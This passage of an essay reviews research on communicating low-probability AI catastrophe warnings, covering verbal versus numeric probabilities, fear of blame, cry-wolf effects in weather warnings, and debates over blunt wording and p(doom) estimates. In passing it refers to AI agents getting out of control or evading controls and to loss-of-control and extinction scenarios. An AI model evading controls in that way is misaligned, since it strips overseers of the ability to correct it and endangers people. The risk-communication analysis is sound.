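A forecaster who cared only about reputation might therefore avoid numbers. If an adviser gave many forecasts of events that each had a 25% chance, the larger experiment's figures imply that writing "unlikely" instead of "25%" would lower credibility by 0.80 standard deviations when the event happened and raise it by 0.46 when it didn't, for an average gain of about 0.15. If the events had a 10% chance and the effects stayed the same size, the average gain would be about 0.33. The calculation is rough because each participant judged only one forecast, but the incentive to avoid numbers gets stronger as the events get rarer.

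This would leave the adviser's clients worse off. Participants in the larger experiment who had read "unlikely" thought it meant 48% on average, though they disagreed widely and some may have given the chance that the stock would not rise. By contrast, people who complete the floodwater sentence use "unlikely" for distances the water has no chance of reaching. A writer who describes a 10% risk only as "unlikely" can't be sure whether readers will think the chance is about even or zero.

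### Stocks and floods

A stock tip is an odd substitute for a warning about AI because "unlikely" referred to a gain, and so advised people to do nothing. When the stock fell, this advice had saved them money. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe wants people to take precautions, usually expensive ones, despite the low probability. If the catastrophe doesn't occur, those who followed the advice have paid for precautions they apparently didn't need. They may resent the expense even if they give the forecaster some credit for having said "unlikely".

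The stock experiments suggest that this difference could matter. In the larger one, the adviser never explicitly recommended buying or not buying, but participants rated how clearly the adviser had communicated a recommendation and how clearly the adviser had communicated a probability. They rated "unlikely" as conveying the recommendation more clearly than the probability, and "about a 25% chance" as conveying the probability more clearly. The adviser's credibility was higher when a clear recommendation had turned out well and lower when a clear one had turned out badly, with a correlation of 0.60. If people judge forecasters mainly by the advice they hear in the forecast, results from advice not to act may not apply to advice to act.

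Once the researchers allowed for the recommendation, how close the stated probability had been to the outcome made no further difference to credibility. For the people who read percentages, this was a weak test, because every percentage was either 25% or 75%, so a forecast could be wrong by only 25 or 75 points. The experiment could not show whether people would think better of someone who had said 10% than of someone who had said 40%.

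Flood forecasts are closer to risk warnings than stock forecasts are. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2017) compared "unlikely" events that occur with "likely" events that don't. As in the stock experiments, using numbers helped preserve credibility only when the stated probability was low.

That left open whether the direction of a phrase was responsible, because a percentage differs from a word in other ways. Jenkins and Harris compared words with words in a later poster that shares the paper's main title, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*. They had 436 people read a forecast of how far a river would flood. When the probability was low, some read that it was "doubtful" that the water would extend 7 km, and others that there was a "small chance". The water then got that far. When the probability was high, the phrases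 were "not entirely definite" and "good chance", and the water did not get that far. Other participants read a range of percentages instead.

Participants were more surprised, and rated the prediction as less correct, when the phrase had pointed away from what happened. Credibility did not always follow this pattern. At the high probability, the expert who had said "good chance" lost more credibility than the one who had said "not entirely definite", but at the low probability, "doubtful" and "small chance" did not differ significantly in their effect on credibility.

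This fits poorly with the explanation of the volcano study, which had predicted that a positive phrase would protect an expert's credibility when an unlikely event occurred. Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" may be too ambiguous in its direction to have much effect. In pilot tests, people took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%, so the expert who said "good chance" had also given a higher probability of a flood that never came. Directionality clearly affects whether people think a forecast was right, but it is less certain that it always affects whether they trust the forecaster.

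The "good chance" result is still the closest these experiments come to a false alarm. An expert drew attention to a possible flood, no flood occurred, and people trusted the expert less than if the expert had worded the same forecast to emphasise safety. None of the experiments tested a low-probability warning of harm followed by news that the harm had not occurred.

### The fear of blame

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested warnings of that kind in *Crying wolf*, as part of ten studies with 5,342 people. Most of the studies were about whether people would give such a warning at all.

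In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. The virus would kill millions, but they could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If "millions" means two million, the vaccine would prevent 100,000 deaths on average, at $100,000 each. Most people would think that cheap. But 19 times out of 20 there would be no virus, and the money would seem wasted.

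Participants were less willing to warn under their own names than anonymously (4.56 against 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7), and they expected more blame if they warned publicly (4.12 against 2.90). Caviola and colleagues had told both groups that the people in charge would take the warning seriously, so the difference in willingness could not have come from a belief that anonymous warnings are more effective.

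The reluctance was greater for unlikely risks than for likely ones. A further 539 Americans imagined warning about a storm. Some read that it was very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, and the others that it was almost certain (99%) and would kill one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. People were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely, though the difference was less than half a point on the scale. Participants in China were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity with both kinds of storm. In a similar scenario, 498 elected local officials in the United States considered warning the public about a possible loss of revenue. They also preferred anonymity more for an unlikely loss of $100 million than for a nearly certain loss of $1 million.

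Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers imagined warning the public and the government about two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for. One risk was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but moderate. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risk (an average of 3.56) than for warning of the likely one (2.96).

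These were imagined warnings, and a researcher who worries about criticism might still speak up. But if fear of blame keeps some researchers quiet, the public will hear more from those who think the risk is high, since they have less reason to expect embarrassment. Averaging the numbers in news stories will then give too high an estimate of expert opinion. A private survey of researchers, such as the 2024 survey of 1,580, avoids this problem, at least among those who reply.

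People were much more willing to warn if others had already done so, and in a simulation one warning could set off a series of them. Hubinger gave his figure in reply to Coxon, which fits this pattern, although he may have been ready to give it anyway. People were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence of the danger, such as an asteroid visible to anybody, but people warning about AI rarely have evidence that clear.

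Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously by publishing their evidence and expertise but not their names. This would protect experts from blame if the harm did not occur. It would also make their calibration harder for readers to check, unless the system grouped each person's forecasts under a pseudonym.

### Whether the fear is justified

Outcome bias works against people who warn of a harm that never occurs. In their eighth study, Caviola and colleagues found that judges and lawyers considered the decision to warn less justifiable if the risk did not occur. Part of a judge's job is to decide whether somebody acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, so other people are unlikely to resist this bias much better.

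The ninth study is the most useful for anyone writing a warning. When a risk did not occur, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said how likely it was. Caviola and colleagues recommend making clear that a risk is unlikely but worth addressing.

This supports Hubinger's choice to give a figure over Coxon's choice not to. It also shows a weakness of "could", because people who blame an author don't check whether the sentence was strictly false. If it gave no likelihood, they can assume that the author expected a catastrophe.

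The ninth study doesn't contradict the stock experiments, because Caviola and colleagues compared a warning that stated a likelihood with one that did not, whereas the stock experiments compared two ways of stating a likelihood. Both results would make sense if, when an event does not occur, people think better of someone who had led them to expect that. A warning without a likelihood gives no indication that the harm will probably not occur, while a low percentage implies it and "unlikely" states it directly.

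### "Unlikely, but worth preparing for"

The findings suggest a wording that gives the number, says what it implies and then explains why people should act anyway. For the invented catastrophe in which AI systems cause at least 10,000 deaths, it might read:

"There is about a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030. That is unlikely, but it would be bad enough to be worth preparing for."

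Suppose 2030 ends without a catastrophe. The author had said in plain words that there probably wouldn't be one, which should earn some of the credit the stock adviser got for "unlikely". The author had also separated the forecast from the advice. A critic of the precautions can argue that 10% was too high, or that the precautions were excessive for a 10% risk, but can't reasonably complain that the author promised a catastrophe.

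If the catastrophe does occur, having called it "unlikely" hurts the forecaster's credibility. The volcanologist who said "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost more credibility than the one who gave only the number. That is a reason to put the number first, although in the volcano study this clearly helped only with how correct the prediction seemed. The volcanologist had not told anyone to prepare. A person who said "worth preparing for" before a disaster would probably get more sympathy, but these experiments did not test that.

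The wording of a warning may hurt its credibility more before anyone knows the outcome than afterwards. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied the terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, prescribes for low-probability events. They argue that negative terms such as "unlikely" can make people doubt that scientists agree or have good evidence. They recommend positive phrases for the same level of uncertainty, so by their advice an AI risk warning would use "a small chance" instead of "unlikely".

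For AI the doubt would be partly justified, because researchers disagree about the risk. But "unlikely" could make readers think that a 10% estimate has less support than it does. Following the climate advice will make an author more persuasive today, though following the stock experiments may make the author look better in 2031. Since a warning is meant to get people to act before the harm occurs, being persuasive today should usually come first. The author can drop "unlikely" and keep the rest: "There is about a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030. That is a small chance, but it is worth preparing for." Adding "and a 90% chance that it does not" would state the other half of the forecast without a negative probability word such as "unlikely". The experiments did not test that version, so its effect on credibility is a guess.

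Each version commits an author to more than a bare figure does, because "unlikely" and "a small chance" both imply an upper limit on the estimate. Hubinger could not honestly have added either to "more than 10%" if he thought the true figure might be 60%. If he thought it was close to 10%, adding one would have given readers important information that he left out of his post.

The phrase "worth preparing for" can also become an excuse. Somebody could say it about almost any disaster, and nobody can show that it was wrong unless the author says how much the preparation would cost. A precaution that fully prevents a harm with a 10% probability is worth taking only if it costs less than a tenth of what the harm would. An author who asks for safety tests costing a company a few million dollars is therefore making a much weaker claim than one who asks the whole industry to stop. Readers can hold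 an author to the phrase only if the author names the precaution and the probability below which they would stop asking for it.

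## Repeated false alarms: evidence from weather warnings

People in the volcano, flood and stock experiments judged a forecaster only once, so those experiments don't show whether repeated false alarms erode trust, as they did in the story of the shepherd boy. Weather warnings are better for studying this because forecasters issue them often and people soon find out whether the storm came.

### Salting the roads

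LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 students play a game in which they kept a town's roads free of ice for 60 winter nights. Each night, a student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, such as 34°F, and a computer program's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing, but brought a $5,000 penalty if it didn't. After deciding, the student saw the actual temperature. The money in the game was imaginary, but students who managed it well were paid a few real dollars.

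At these costs, salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is at least 20% (1,000/5,000). LeClerc and Joslyn set the program to advise salting at that threshold for some students and at 10%, 30% or 40% for others. Some students at each threshold also saw the probability of freezing. A separate group saw only the temperature forecast.

LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results. Every student faced the same 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of warnings given for nights that did not freeze. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. Compliance compares how often students did what the program advised with how often students without the program happened to do the same, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

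| Program advised salting at | Warnings | False-alarm rate | Freezes with no warning | Trust: advice only / with probability | Compliance: advice only / with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

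The program that warned at 10% gave nine more false alarms than the one that warned at 20%. Averaged over students with and without the probability, trust was 2.33 for the 10% program and 2.63 for the 20% program, and compliance was 1.05 and 1.16. So false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but only slightly. LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

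Warning less often did not solve the problem. The program that warned only when the chance of a freeze reached 40% had the fewest false alarms, and students trusted it about as much as any other program, but they ignored its advice. LeClerc thinks this may be because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

Adding the probability worked better. Among students whose program warned at a 20% chance of freezing, those who also saw the probability complied more, and their decisions cost about $59 less a night on average. They also trusted the program more, though that difference could more easily have been due to chance. Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to compliance, decisions or trust.

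The probability could fairly easily have a larger effect than the reduction in false alarms, because raising the threshold to 30% cut the false-alarm rate only from 64% to 60%. All four programs were wrong more often than right when they advised salting, so we can't tell from this experiment how much people would value a program whose warnings usually came true.

### When the forecasts get worse

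A few years earlier, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) had used a similar game to see what happens when a forecaster becomes less accurate. In the version LeClerc describes, 304 students played for 120 nights with a $6,000 penalty. The forecast temperature was wrong by an average of 3.3°F for half of the game and 6.5°F for the other half. Some students saw only the temperature, some also saw advice, and others saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100.

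Students who saw a probability trusted the forecasts more. On a five-point scale, trust was 2.58 with percentages and 2.82 with days out of 100, compared with 2.14 with the temperature alone. When the forecasts got worse, trust fell in every group, and LeClerc found no reliable sign that it fell less among students who saw a probability. But seeing a probability limited the damage to their decisions. The cost of their mistakes, relative to the best possible choices, rose by $264 a night with a percentage and $382 a night with the temperature alone.

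*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2012 paper as evidence that numbers soften the loss of trust caused by errors. LeClerc's results support the more modest claim that forecasters who give numbers start with more trust. Gulacsik and colleagues found the same advantage in their own experiment, where 489 students decided whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms. Students trusted percentages more than the official labels "watch" and "warning" or a colour code, even though the forecast for each storm changed up to seven times.

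The order of the good and bad forecasts also mattered. Students who saw the accurate forecasts first rated their trust in them at 2.86. Students who saw the inaccurate ones first rated their trust in those at 2.02, and in the accurate ones that followed at only 2.36. LeClerc concluded that lost trust could not be regained, although these figures show a partial recovery. More worryingly, including a probability did not raise trust among students who had started with the inaccurate forecasts.

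These experiments all come from one university, but *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found something similar elsewhere. In one version of its 100-round game, people could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. When paying was the better choice, people who saw the probability of the loss paid 88% of the time, while those who saw only a recommendation to pay did so 62% of the time. Both groups became less willing to pay as false alarms accumulated, but the decline was larger among those who saw only the recommendation. Explaining how the recommendation was worked out did not clearly make people follow it more often.

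### Tornadoes

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. If false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, more people should die in tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this using casualty records in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate raised expected deaths from a tornado by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, other things being equal. The US weather service has since reduced false alarms but missed more tornadoes as a result, a trade-off that Simmons defended in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

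*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a survey to study people's thinking, which casualty records don't show. It linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to shelter next time. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior, though, and people may act differently during a real warning.

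Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had actually done during 17 storms or warnings, usually within a few weeks of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. But a county's actual rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, which is odd if the residents were reacting to the false alarms. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the rate. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. The finding is also less certain because only 11% of the households in the sample took part.

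A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Actual and perceived false-alarm rates were again unrelated, but this time the actual rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false.

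Experiments can avoid the problem of differences between counties because researchers decide who gets the false alarms. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment with people in the UK. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants read a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if the stated chance was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for protection. For nine seasons, one group often read exaggerated forecasts, such as 60% when the true chance was 15%. More than half of this group's warnings were likely to be false, compared with just over a quarter for people who read accurate forecasts.

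The people who had read exaggerated forecasts offered less for protection after a warning, so stating a probability did not prevent the cry-wolf effect. However, the effect was small compared with that of the probability itself. They still offered more when the stated probability was higher, even though many of the earlier numbers had been wrong.

This evidence suggests that false alarms probably make later warnings somewhat less effective. The effect is much smaller than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and it is hard to detect outside a laboratory.

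### Why a probability might help

The warning "Salt the roads" implies that ice is coming, so it looks like a mistake if the night is mild. But a driver who hears that there is a 30% chance of ice knows to expect seven out of ten such nights to be mild. Bolton and Katok suggest that the damage from a false alarm depends on how much more certain the warning seemed than was justified.

A probability also lets people set their own threshold for acting, which is useful when they have different amounts to lose. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which people ignored evacuation orders because they felt the orders didn't account for their own situation, rather than because of earlier false alarms.

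But people are not very good at choosing a threshold. In the game with the $6,000 penalty, the best rule was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students who saw percentages and reported using a threshold set it at 31% on average. Of the 155 students who saw a number in either form, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature.

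A warning of a 10% risk may persuade people to do nothing when they ought to act, because the number is low. LeClerc addressed this by giving the number and the advice together, which led to the best decisions of any format in a later version of the game. This supports following "a 10% chance" with "worth preparing for" and naming the precaution.

### From icy roads to AI

Almost everything that helped the students learn in the salting game is missing from a warning about AI. The students saw 60 outcomes in one sitting, each a temperature reading, whereas someone who read Hubinger's warning in September 2026 will wait ten years for a single outcome. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, cautions that people respond differently to one false alarm than to a series of them, so we can infer little from the size of the effect in the game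 about how people will respond in 2036.

AI risk warnings can also have a higher false-alarm rate than the 53–68% that LeClerc and Joslyn tested. When a well-calibrated author warns of harms that each have a 10% chance of occurring, nine in ten of those warnings will be false alarms. For extinction warnings, anyone who calculates the rate will find that it is 100%, because extinction would leave no one to calculate it. It is somewhat reassuring that residents of counties where every tornado warning had been false seemed no less willing to shelter. But those residents knew that tornadoes were real and had seen what they did to other towns.

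Probabilities helped the students partly because the chance of freezing varied from 8% to 51%, so they could tell which nights were dangerous. An author who repeats "10% within the next decade" every year gives readers no such help. Someone who publishes many short-term forecasts about AI, with different probabilities and clear results, is more like the weather forecaster.

People may disagree about whether an AI warning was a false alarm. They disagree about what the term means even for tornadoes. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, about 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning given without good cause, and one person said "they lied to us". AI warnings leave far more room for disagreement. Someone who had warned that AI agents would get out of control could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as proof,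 and a critic could reply that nobody died.

According to PrepareCenter's note, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. The weather service has no system for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, let alone why. Someone who writes a warning about AI could easily do better by returning to it when its date passes, repeating the original probability and explaining what did and didn't happen.

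False alarms about AI may also do less damage than those in the game, where students paid $1,000 each time they salted a road that didn't freeze. Most people who read that AI might kill everyone carry on as before, so they have no loss to resent. A company that delayed a product because of the warning would have more reason to remember it.

Many people warn about AI, and this difference is the hardest to allow for. The students dealt with one program, and Americans get their official tornado warnings from one weather service. That service suffers for its own false alarms, so it has a reason to limit them. Jones's complaint grouped AI warnings from people who often disagreed with each other, and Mueller's list of failed predictions even included one about nuclear war.

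If readers judge all authors by one combined record of false alarms, an author who says 10% loses credibility when authors who said "will" are wrong, and those authors lose less than they would if they were judged alone. None of the weather experiments tested this, because none had rival forecasters. A careful author can't stop others from exaggerating, but can put a name, a number and a date on a warning so that readers who want to judge it separately can.

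## Two objections to giving a number

Some people who warn about AI avoid stating a probability because they think it makes the danger sound optional, which could weaken the warning now. Some of their critics also object to giving a probability, but because they think nobody knows enough to estimate one. These critics question whether anyone should have believed the warning's author.

### The case for urgent language

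Politicians hear every week that something is urgent, and a heavily qualified warning is the easiest to put off. Campaigners who favour blunt language argue that a warning must sound like an emergency to prompt emergency action. Someone who smells gas, for example, doesn't tell the neighbours that there is a 10% chance of an explosion. Some add that overconfidence loses them only the respect of technical people, who don't pass laws.

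Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners notice how speakers feel about their own beliefs, so people who sound ashamed of thinking AI will kill everyone encourage others to find the idea shameful. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, which could start in as little as three years.

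Soares had also advised the people drafting SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. They didn't follow his advice, and the bill was vetoed. One drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too mild to be credible, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he wrote. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

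His best evidence is the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. A reader who finishes a book has also seen far more of the argument than someone who sees a headline.

Soares says in a footnote that the cowardice he objects to lies in what people say, not in their tone, and that overconfidence can cause a backlash. His advice is therefore to say what you believe, and a researcher who believes that the risk is 10% follows it by writing "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everybody", which is blunt enough. Writing that AI "will" kill everybody would hide the researcher's real opinion, as the dinner guests hid theirs.

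That still leaves the practical worry that people will shrug at 10%.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

People think less of an adviser who sounds unsure, but they don't seem to mind uncertain advice itself. In 11 studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) gave 4,806 people advice about an uncertain event, then had them rate the advice or choose between two advisers.

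Many of the events were sports games, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording. People rated advisers lower when they began with "I am not sure, but" than when they simply said that the Chicago Cubs would win. An adviser who gave the Cubs a 57% chance was rated at least as highly as one who said they would win, and so were advisers who called one team "more likely" to win or predicted a total score of between 197 and 217 points. When people had to choose, most preferred an adviser who gave uncertain advice. The exception was "probably", which people disliked hearing from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

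An author can therefore say "there is a 10% chance" firmly, and should probably cut "I'm no expert, but". However, the Cubs forecast was for an outcome that was more likely than not, at 57%. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, participants also preferred figures such as 73% or 85% to figures near 50%. A 10% warning is about something that probably won't happen, and listeners who want clear guidance may hear it as 90% confidence that the harm won't occur.

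People may also like an adviser and ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...?* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured what people did with advice in 12 more studies with 17,615 participants. Ten studies were about American sports, one was about deaths from Covid-19 and one was about other people's preferences. Participants made a prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. In most studies they chose which prediction to submit, and accurate predictions earned a bonus.

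In 12 studies by Gaertig and Simmons, some participants saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the studies, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, though not every difference was statistically significant. Neither the width of the range nor knowing how well the adviser had done before made a difference. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know the exact score isn't very believable, and that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable.

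A predicted range of 30–60 for a football score can be checked against the final score, but a single event can't show whether a probability range of "5–15%" was right. Following the advice was also free, whereas slowing down an industry is expensive. These studies are good evidence against the idea that uncertainty puts people off, but they don't show that a small probability is enough to make a government act. The campaigners have some reason to worry, because students in LeClerc's road-salting game who saw a low percentage often skipped a precaution that was worth taking.

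### Confident and wrong

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested how a speaker's confidence affects their credibility when they turn out to be mistaken. They had 108 people read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who both identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was sure and the other was not. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6, then learned that both had picked the wrong man, and later that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver.

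Another 109 people read the same statements but learned that both witnesses were right. They then learned from security camera footage that the passenger's back was turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness |
|---|---|---|
| First group: the statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
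| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Second group: the statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

In the first group, the confident witness started about 0.6 points ahead and lost 1.7 points because of the mistake. The twin restored most of that loss, but not all. Being unsure did not hurt the other witness, even when he turned out to be right.

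Someone who writes that AI "will" cause a catastrophe by the end of 2030 is in the same position as the confident witness if 2030 ends without one. Having had good reasons should reduce the loss of trust, but explaining them may take pages of technical argument, whereas anybody can understand the excuse of an identical twin. Publishing the reasons beforehand would help. The second group's ratings suggest that reasons matter even when the author turns out to be right, since people trusted the confident witness less once they knew he had been guessing.

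The unsure witness is only roughly comparable to an author who gives a 10% chance of harm, because the witness had identified the wrong man, while a 10% forecast is not wrong just because the harm does not occur.

### A lecture and some focus groups

There is a little direct evidence about blunt warnings of AI catastrophe. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. He then spent 35 minutes talking with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

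About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven brackets, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one bracket. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

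Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no control group. Some may have raised their answers because they had just heard Soares speak, or because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Nobody heard a more hedged version of the talk, so the survey can't show that bluntness persuaded them. It does show that a blunt talk need not drive away an audience that came to hear one.

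Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compared two versions of a warning in focus groups where people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August version instead described the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and they no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

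Engagious gives no number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by adding an admission in August that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the improvement seems to have come from including a real incident, which an author can do with a 10% estimate as easily as with "will". In July, participants had also supported all six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The urgent language may therefore not be necessary for rules as modest as incident reporting, though Soares would reply that modest rules won't save anyone.

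None of this research measured whether people still trusted someone whose warning of a future harm did not come true. The Harvard audience answered the second survey the same evening, and Gaertig and Simmons collected responses for their football studies before the games began. Pozzi and Mazzarella did measure trust after an error, but the error was about something that had already happened. The closest evidence is still the study by Caviola and colleagues in which, after a harm did not occur, people trusted the warner more if the warner had said how likely it was.

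So urgent wording may gain attention now and lose trust later, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how probable the danger is. Suppose, as a simplification, that the attention matters only if the danger is real and the lost trust matters only if it isn't. An author who puts the danger at 90% then gives the attention nine times the weight of the lost trust. An author who puts it at 10% gives the lost trust nine times the weight of the attention, so the ratio of benefit to harm is 81 times lower. Someone almost certain of disaster has little reason to care about looking foolish in 2036. Most AI researchers are far less certain, and should expect to still be around then and to be blamed for a false alarm.

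### No basis for a number

The critics' objection would apply even if everyone found "10%" persuasive. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for it with AI because a number sounds as if somebody calculated it.

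A forecaster can calculate a probability by counting similar cases, which are called a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

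A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger impacts are, so they can estimate how often a huge one will hit. The danger from AI depends on inventions and governments, and we have no comparable theory of either.

Without cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of them said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%. Participants' written reasons included speculation that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run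 faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe about very small risks. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. If ε is the 1% floor, the gap between their average Brier scores is roughly ε³, or one in a million. Luck also affects the averages, and over *N* forecasts its effect shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*. Detecting the gap therefore takes around 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, about a hundred million are enough.

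This is a severe problem for a forecaster who says 1% when the truth might be one in a million, but a much smaller one for a forecaster who says 10% when the truth is 1%. Fifty forecasts would usually expose the second exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty unrelated events a 10% chance. If their true probability is 1%, there is a 91% chance that at most one of them happens. If it really is 10%, that chance is only 3%.

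But they would expose it only for those fifty events, which would not include extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would not expect aliens just because a brilliant election forecaster predicted a landing. They do accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. A forecaster who has been right about AI agents evading controls deserves more attention on loss of control than one who has been right about elections, but forecasting the last step, to extinction, still takes judgement.

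They also suspect that the judgements are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high "p(doom)", one's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a sign of commitment. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. The public may also not know what to do with the result. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%.

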